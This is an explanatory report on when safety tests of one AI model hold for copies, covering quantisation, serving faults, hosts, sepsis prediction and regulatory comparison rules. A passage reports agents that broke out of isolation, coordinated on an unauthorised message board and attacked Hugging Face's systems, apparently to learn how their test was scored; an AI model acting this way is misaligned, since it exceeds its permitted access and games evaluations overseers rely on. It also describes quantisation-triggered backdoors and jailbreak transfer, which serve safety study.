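A company that downloads a model's weights can easily check that its copy is exact by computing a checksum, a short code that depends on every digit in the file, and comparing it with the developer's. If the codes match, the copy contains everything the original learned, including its faults. But running the model also requires processors and software, and usually involves added instructions and filters. All of these can differ from what the developer used in testing, and so can the users.

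### How other people's requests change an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one, normally with some randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time.

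The same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

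The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, as it does in training. That order can change with the *batch size*, the number of requests a server handles together, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each part of the processor can add up the numbers for its own requests, but with a small batch some parts would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and then combines the pieces. A common explanation was that the order varies because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but when the engineers repeated one large multiplication on a graphics processor, the result never changed.

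This matters when two words have almost the same score. "Queens" may score slightly higher than a rival word with one order of additions and slightly lower with another. Each later word depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer.

The fix was to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Even with this fix, a different processor or a new version of the software may round differently.

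A harmful answer would also come back 1,000 times, so repeatable answers aren't necessarily safe. But this variation makes a single refusal weaker evidence, because an exact copy on a busier server might comply with a borderline request that the original refused once in testing. In the failure-set model, the situation includes the number of other people using the server, which a tester wouldn't normally record.

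### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Hosts often save memory by *quantisation*, storing the weights at lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. In practice, the software chooses a separate scale for each small group of weights. The result is no longer an exact copy, although people usually call it the same model and rely on tests of the original.

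Quantisation changes individual replies much more than it changes the overall rate of harmful ones. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantised copies. At 8 bits, 7 to 35 per cent of the copies' replies matched the originals' word for word. The judgement of whether a reply was harmful changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. But these changes went in both directions, and no model's overall rate of harmful replies moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

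The results at 4 bits are less reassuring and depend heavily on the rounding method. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about 7 billion weights each in several formats. The formats whose names start with Q come from a popular program for running models on personal computers. AWQ and GPTQ are two other widely used methods.

| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Models tested | Largest change in refusals, in percentage points |
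|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

In nine cases, a model's refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while its text-quality score held steady or rose. Refusals were measured slightly differently here than in the table. Seven of the nine cases used AWQ or GPTQ. A host that checked only text quality would probably have approved all nine. Other AI models judged the answers, with no human check, but all nine cases remained when a stronger model replaced the main judge.

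Quantisation can make a model less safe or more cautious. In one of Kaya's tests, a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model produced harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, up from 18.0 per cent. In another test, a 4-bit copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

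To find out why, Kaya changed the weights of the first two models by random amounts with the same total size as the rounding errors. On average, this had almost no effect. Moving each weight in the opposite direction to its real rounding error reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of errors. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted the change in behaviour, and Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model.

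Some reported effects of quantisation come partly from the measurement. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests both before and after quantisation, but words its refusals differently afterwards. If a detector recognises 90 per cent of the old refusals and 80 per cent of the new ones, the measured refusal rate will fall from 72 to 64 per cent even though the model refuses just as often.

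Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, looked for such errors in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Their original detector searched for set phrases and missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe. The corrected detector showed an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. Using labels from two people, they put the drop at 3.6 points and the rise in harmful answers at 2.6 points. Results varied widely between models, and one model's refusals fell by 18.5 points. The human labels are also an unreliable standard, because the two people labelled only 100 answers and often disagreed.

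Abbas and colleagues also found that one 8-bit method made answers depend on which other requests were in the same batch. In each of six models, the number of answers that changed when the batch was rearranged was 57 to 119 per cent of the number that changed because of quantisation. Their 4-bit method did not have this problem, so higher precision doesn't guarantee steadier answers.

Other researchers' results are equally mixed. Abbas and colleagues cite Prasad and Pal (2026), who found that 4-bit quantisation had little effect on safety in most models and that the temperature setting had a larger effect. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the earlier evidence on quantising finished models inconclusive, and mentions one study in which larger models behaved more consistently across methods. None of the three studies described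 in detail here included a model close in size to the leading models.

For small models, 8-bit copies usually refuse about as often as the originals, but each 4-bit copy needs its own safety test. That test also guards against sabotage. Kaya cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which an attacker prepared a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, so tests of the original would have missed the danger.

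### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a developer can serve its own model badly. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor and aims for the same answer quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September that year.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of requests on Amazon's cloud service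 and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Customers using the same model therefore had very different chances of meeting the fault, depending on which service they used.

Another fault, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

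The last fault was in a compiler, and it sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. Engineers had noticed likely tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault. The deeper fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear when someone turned on debugging tools.

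Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries them on a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 90 to 50 per cent on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall rate drops by

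0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points.

A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the drop would be too small for it to detect. If 16 per cent of requests were affected, the drop would be 6.4 points, which the same test should detect, but only if its questions were routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

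The account covers answer quality and gives no figures for harmful answers. A fault that makes a model drop its most likely word could plausibly affect refusals as well as code, but these incidents provide no evidence that it did.

### When other companies run the model

The variation can be greater when the developer and the host are different companies. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check this. It published a test for comparing hosts. According to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, the test sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

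The requests test *tool calls*, in which a model writes an instruction for another program, such as a search engine. The instruction has to follow a set format or the program can't use it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service, but 218 when an engineer ran it on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use.

Most of the trouble came from how the software prepared the prompt. The prompt should end with a marker showing that K2's turn has begun. vLLM left it out because, for security reasons, it ignored any option that a model's files did not declare. Without the marker, K2 tended to continue the user's text instead of answering it. vLLM also turned empty messages into a list, which appeared in the prompt as stray code, and it discarded some usable tool calls because their labels were in an unexpected form. Moonshot's own service avoided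 the label problem by correcting the labels in earlier messages before K2 read them.

Moonshot changed the files that accompany the weights, without retraining the model, and valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). So a few lines of formatting, some of them Moonshot's, had caused most of the missing calls.

In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports that differences between hosts are widespread. It says wrong settings for temperature and similar options caused many of the odd results that users had reported. It now offers six checks, including one that uses very long answers to expose quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains when rival hosts look unreliable. But the vLLM engineer confirmed the problem independently,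 and Moonshot helped fix it.

Other models show the same pattern. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published a chart of how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored on a mathematics competition when different companies hosted it. Six of the eleven hosts had a median score of 93.3 per cent, while Amazon had 83.3 per cent and Microsoft's Azure had 80.0 per cent. CompactifAI had only 36.7 per cent, but its business is compressing models, so it may not have been running the original weights.

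A customer usually can't see which weights a host is running. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists an older version, a cheaper substitute and a quantised copy among the possibilities. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 services that resell access to models by asking factual questions near the limit of what each model knows. Seven services gave answers statistically inconsistent with those of the model they claimed to offer.

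A mismatch doesn't prove that the host cheated. In *Forty Questions* (2026), one host's version of Kimi K2.5 gave answers typical of the older K2. But when the researchers switched off written reasoning on other hosts' versions of K2.5, the ones that gave usable answers also looked like K2. The test therefore could not distinguish K2 from K2.5 with reasoning switched off. Either would be a problem for a customer relying on safety tests of K2.5 with reasoning switched on.

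*DiFR* (2025) offers a more direct check, in which an auditor who has the weights recomputes a host's answers and tests whether the differences are small enough to be rounding error. This works for open-weight models, but customers can't use it on models whose weights are secret. A dishonest host could also run the right model for requests at temperature zero, where auditing is easiest, and a worse model for all other requests.

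### Safeguards outside the weights

After the repairs, K2 on vLLM still produced more than 300 invalid tool calls. Sometimes it called a tool that wasn't available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. On Moonshot's service it produced none, because a component called the Enforcer prevents the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. The Enforcer is not part of the weights, and vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect record therefore didn't show that the same weights would do as well elsewhere.

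Filters against misuse raise the same problem. Suppose a model on its own gives harmful answers to a share a of dangerous requests, and a filter misses a share m of those answers. The whole system then fails on a share

a × m

of the requests. If a is 5 per cent and m is 2 per cent, the system fails on one request in a thousand. A model that fails on 0.2 per cent, behind a filter that misses half of its harmful answers, gives the same result. Tests of the complete systems can't tell the two apart. Without the filters, one model is 25 times as likely as the other to give a harmful answer.

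In 2026, Anthropic offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. A single system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, covers both. In the card, dated June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

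Both judgements concern what the weights can do, so they also apply to Fable 5, whatever its users are allowed to see, and would apply to a stolen copy. A claim about how rarely Fable 5 users obtain dangerous help would depend on the filters, the access rules and Anthropic's monitoring of accounts. Extending that claim to Mythos 5 would require a separate test of its safeguards, even though the weights are the same.

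Hosts can also add text to a prompt without telling anyone. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of tokens the researchers sent with the number hosts reported receiving. Five of nine services reported extra tokens, which suggests that the host had put hidden instructions in front of the prompt. Such instructions may be harmless or even make the model more careful, but a safety test run without them examined a different system from the one customers use.

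### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can install a model exactly as the developer supplied it and still get much worse results than the developer reported. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, developed the model with data from three health systems and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals.

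Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined the records of 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 per cent.

The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert level the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved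 sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert level does matter, because a lower level catches more cases and also causes more false alarms. But it can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't depend on the alert level.

Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, but the two evaluations also measured different things. Epic defined sepsis partly through hospitals' billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. A model that raises its score after such an order looks accurate but gives the doctor no new information. A larger Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. The model did well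 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, but little better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Epic's figures may therefore have overstated the model's accuracy even at the hospitals that supplied the original data.

Other studies give clearer evidence that conditions of use matter. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model was less accurate where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. Wong and colleagues also studied 24 hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. As with Ariane 5, the software had not changed. In this case it was even in the same hospitals, but a new disease had changed the patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, since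 many COVID patients were dangerously ill, but nurses had to deal with more than twice as many per patient.

The model can also be useful in the right setting. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients with high scores to have their alerts shown to staff or hidden. Patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so part of the benefit came from how the hospital organised its response.

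In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic was revising the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also gives each hospital different weights. A validation at Michigan is then much weaker evidence about the model in Cleveland, so every hospital needs a test of its own version.

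### Many copies at once

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. Whether they fail together depends on something that an ordinary test doesn't measure. Suppose three copies each review a proposed action, which goes ahead only if all three approve, and a test shows that the model wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If chance decides each mistake, so that every dangerous action has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each copy, all three will approve

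0.1³ = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If the model always approves the same tenth of dangerous actions and never the rest, all three will approve one in ten. A test that presents each action once gives 10 per cent in both cases. To tell them apart, the tester has to present the same action many times.

Real models are somewhere between the two cases, but closer to the second than a developer would like. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, copies from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same jailbreak prompts, even when their safety training differed slightly. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on one copy can use it on all of them within minutes. The developer therefore has much less time for repairs than an airline usually has after the first failure in its fleet.

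Copies can also influence one another. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own by using tools) broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

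The agents may have acted alike because they shared a model, or because some persuaded others. The number that joined fits both explanations. If each agent independently had a 58 per cent chance of attacking, one would expect about 700 out of 1,200. But persuasion alone could produce the same number. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where each convert persuades R others on average while nearly everyone is still unconverted, the share z that ends up converted satisfies

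z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

With R = 1.5, z is also 58 per cent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured R for these agents.

Repeating the test would help to separate the explanations. If the agents decided independently, the number joining would fall between about 665 and 735 in 95 per cent of repeats. If the attack spread by persuasion, it would sometimes stop after a few agents and sometimes reach hundreds. A more direct experiment would run the same agents with the message board closed, and then run agents based on different models with the board open. Anyone running these experiments would need much stronger isolation than OpenAI had.

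The two causes probably reinforce each other. Agents can't divide up a large job without communicating, so the messages must have helped them coordinate, even if many would have attacked alone. And if the agents share weights, a message that persuades one is likely to persuade others. Suppose ten agents read each convert's messages. If each reader has a 5 per cent chance of joining, R, the average number of agents each convert recruits, is 0.5 and the attack soon dies out. At 15 per cent, R is 1.5 and the attack can spread to most of the group. A safety test of a single agent would miss this difference, because the agent would have no messages to read. The developer also has to test agents in groups, including with communication channels they aren't supposed to have.

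## Rules that let one AI model's tests count for another

A developer that offers a model in several sizes, quantises each one and updates them every few months would struggle to run every safety test on every version. So regulators and developers have written rules for when tests of one model can count for another. Aircraft makers have long had such rules, in type certificates and findings of identicality. The rules for AI are recent and much looser about what has to match.

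### The European Code of Practice

One of the most detailed rules is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. This chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a source of *systemic risk*. Developers that sign must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Before releasing a model, the developer must analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

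A developer can do less testing on a new model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The conditions are in an appendix to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for less testing on cyber-attacks but not on loss of control.

The earlier model first has to count as a *safe reference model*. Normally this means its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent in the report. The developer of the new model must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, the developer is assumed to know enough if it made both models or has everything it would need to assess the reference model itself, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's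 risks are unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if

1. the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
3. the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

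The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report. In return, it is exempt from several duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Yes, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | No |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes | No |
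| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | Yes, with some exceptions | No, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | Yes, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | No |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and file a report. The main thing it avoids is scrutiny by outsiders, who are most likely to notice a difference the developer has missed.

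If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This rule doesn't by itself take the new model off the market, whereas an airworthiness directive can ground every copy of an aircraft at once. But other parts of the Code may require faster action. A serious incident involving the reference model is a reason to revisit the new model's report, and a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards.

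The weakest part of the rule is an exception for older models. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment. The evidence for its safety may be little more than that nothing terrible has happened since its release. Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument, but to make one even for a temperature sensor, they would need records of operating hours and failures, which are missing here.

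### What the comparison saves

The main argument for the rule is that full testing takes time. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most risks. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk within a few years. For 200 models and four risks, one team working on one risk at a time would need

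200 × 4 × 20 = 16,000 working days,

or about 64 years. Many teams would share the work, of course, but qualified evaluators are scarce enough for the Code to make an exception for developers that can't find any.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a typical case in which a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Anthropic's Claude, and plans to release all three. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the comparison with Opus to show that Sonnet is safe too.

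This is sound when the risk depends on what the model can do. If Opus couldn't help anyone build a weapon even with its safeguards switched off, a smaller model with lower scores on every relevant test probably couldn't either. The comparison is much weaker when the large model is safe only because it refuses. Suppose the large model could give useful help with 40 per cent of dangerous tasks but complies with only 1 per cent of requests, so that about 0.4 per cent of requests succeed. If a smaller model could help with only 30 per cent of the tasks but complies with 10 per cent of requests, 3 per cent succeed, which makes it more than seven times as dangerous despite its lower benchmark score. Only the third condition could catch this, and only if the developer has compared the two models' refusals.

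### Three copies under the Code

A copy with identical weights on a new host often wouldn't need the comparison. In most contexts, the Code counts versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model, and the developer doesn't have to repeat any earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The developer must update its report if the model's use or the systems around it change enough to undermine the case for safety. If the developer uses the comparison and the new host has no filter, the copy fails the third condition, even though its benchmark scores are the same.

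That is the right result, but it depends on the developer knowing about the change. Nobody at Moonshot or vLLM meant to drop the marker that K2 needed at the end of its prompt. The chapter also applies to companies that provide models, not to the systems that others build with them. The original developer has to consider the software it can reasonably foresee, but the Code does little about differences between outside hosts that download the same weights.

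A quantised copy should pass the benchmark condition easily, since rounding the weights rarely makes a model more capable. But Kadadekar found that refusals can fall sharply even when text quality holds steady. The models in that study were far smaller than any the Code is meant for, and refusals may fall less in larger ones. A developer that tested only abilities would have no known difference to report. The AI Office could reply that a drop in refusals was foreseeable, since researchers have published such results.

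A model retrained from the same recipe might be the easiest of the three to approve on the original's tests. The developer would know of no difference except the random seed, and two runs usually get similar scores on standard tests. If the recipe is underspecified, those scores won't show whether the new model behaves differently elsewhere, as the copies of BERT did on swapped sentences.

The exact copy without its filter therefore fails the test, while the retrained model, whose weaknesses nobody has looked for, passes. The Code would be better if the quick benchmarks tested refusals and resistance to jailbreaks as well as abilities. These tests would take little work compared with a full assessment and would detect the worst quantised copies. They would be less reliable for a retrained model, which can refuse as often as the original but fail on different prompts.

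The Code also gives no figure for a "negligible" margin of error. Suppose a developer compares two models on ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and both models can really answer about half the questions. If chance errors are independent, the difference between their scores on one benchmark has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 2.2 percentage points.

With no margin, a new model would pass only if it scored no higher than the tested model on all ten benchmarks, which an equally capable model would do about one time in a thousand. With a margin of two standard errors, or 4.5 points, it would pass 79 per cent of the time. But a model whose true score was 4.5 points higher on the one benchmark about weapons would also pass 41 per cent of the time. An AI developer could instead choose the largest acceptable difference first and then work out how many questions to ask. The FAA's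 draft guidance does this for engine parts such as turbine blades, which cost much more than benchmark questions.

The appendix also leaves open whether a model that qualified by comparison can later serve as a reference itself. If it can, small increases could add up over several releases. If five models each qualified by comparison with the one before, and each scored one point higher, the fifth would score five points above the only model that had a full assessment.

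### Putting a trained model into an aircraft

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which sets European standards for aviation electronics, are writing a stricter rule for a narrower problem. Aviation engineers usually train a neural network on large computers on the ground and then have to run it on a small one in the aircraft. The draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers this step, among others.

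*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) explains that the draft's main aim for this step is *semantics preservation*, which means that the network in the aircraft should turn inputs into outputs as the trained network did. Engineers first design, train and verify the network. They then write a description of it, build a version for the aircraft's computer from that description, and check that this version replicates the trained one.

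Like an engineering drawing, the description can omit details. For example, it may call for a border of zeros to keep an image the same size, without specifying which side gets the extra column when the border needs an odd number of them. One program may put that column on the left and another on the right, which shifts everything by a pixel. As Gauffriau and colleagues point out, the program that trains the network exports the description and a different program imports it. The network can change during the export, or later, if the importing software quantises some calculations to suit a specialised chip.

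The draft allows for two kinds of replication. In *exact replication*, the version in the aircraft computes the same function as the trained network. Engineers have to verify that the network's description is complete and that the aircraft's software follows it. If both are true, earlier tests of the network's accuracy still apply, and the remaining checks are on the new computer, such as whether it responds in time. Getting results that match to the last bit would also require fixing the order of additions, because the order affects rounding.

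In *approximate replication*, the outputs may differ slightly, as they will after quantisation. The engineers also have to show how large the difference can be and that the network still performs well enough with it. Suppose a network gives one score for "runway clear" and another for "runway blocked", and picks the higher. If replication changes each score by at most ε, the decision can't change as long as the original scores were more than

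2ε

apart. With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 test images, the engineers might find 150 on which the scores were within 0.04 of each other. Those are the only test images on which the decision could have changed, and they can run them again on the aircraft's computer.

This works only if ε is a proven limit for every possible image. If it is only the largest difference seen in 10,000 tests, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that the next image will exceed it, even if the images in flight are of the same kinds as those in the tests. That might be good enough for a system that advises a pilot, but it falls far short of a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours.

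Under this approach, engineers must check the implementation of a copy with identical weights, and both the implementation and the performance of a quantised copy. A retrained network has new weights, so they must verify it as a new network. This is practical for aircraft because the networks are small and engineers seldom change them.

The joint committee writing the standard dates to 2019, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an FAA meeting that August. By that meeting, the committee had published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024, but still had not published the standard. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, put its first proposed rules for AI out for consultation in November 2025.

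### When developers test again

AI developers also set their own rules for when a new model needs a new safety analysis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, and the company can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A model released between reports gets its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if the model poses a significantly higher risk from misalignment or automated research.

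The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. An earlier version called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Dropping the number was honest, but it leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

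These triggers determine when Anthropic publishes a risk analysis, and a model that doesn't meet them may still go through many tests. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its models. But the trigger for public models depends only on capability, so it could be up to six months before the next Risk Report covers an equally capable model with weaker refusals.

Anthropic doesn't have to do a new analysis when external safeguards change. It commits to keeping the safeguards it has described or reporting noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk. A developer following the EU Code has less freedom. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for the model's safety, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

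The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with deployment more directly. It covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company offers an existing one, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers small updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI therefore has to run at least a quick check on every version, even when it relies on earlier tests.

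Developers also use evidence about old models to argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its latest models could have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere but that nobody has noticed. One of its four arguments against this is the company's experience with earlier models. As with software teams, a run of good results still leaves some chance that the next will be bad. An earlier model also counts as a good result only if somebody would have noticed its misalignment, which is hard to be sure of when misalignment may be hidden.

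The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with smaller models is a poor guide to a larger one. The other three arguments draw on experiments with deliberately flawed training, on the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and on direct tests of the models' behaviour. The direct tests should carry the most weight because only they examine the new models themselves.
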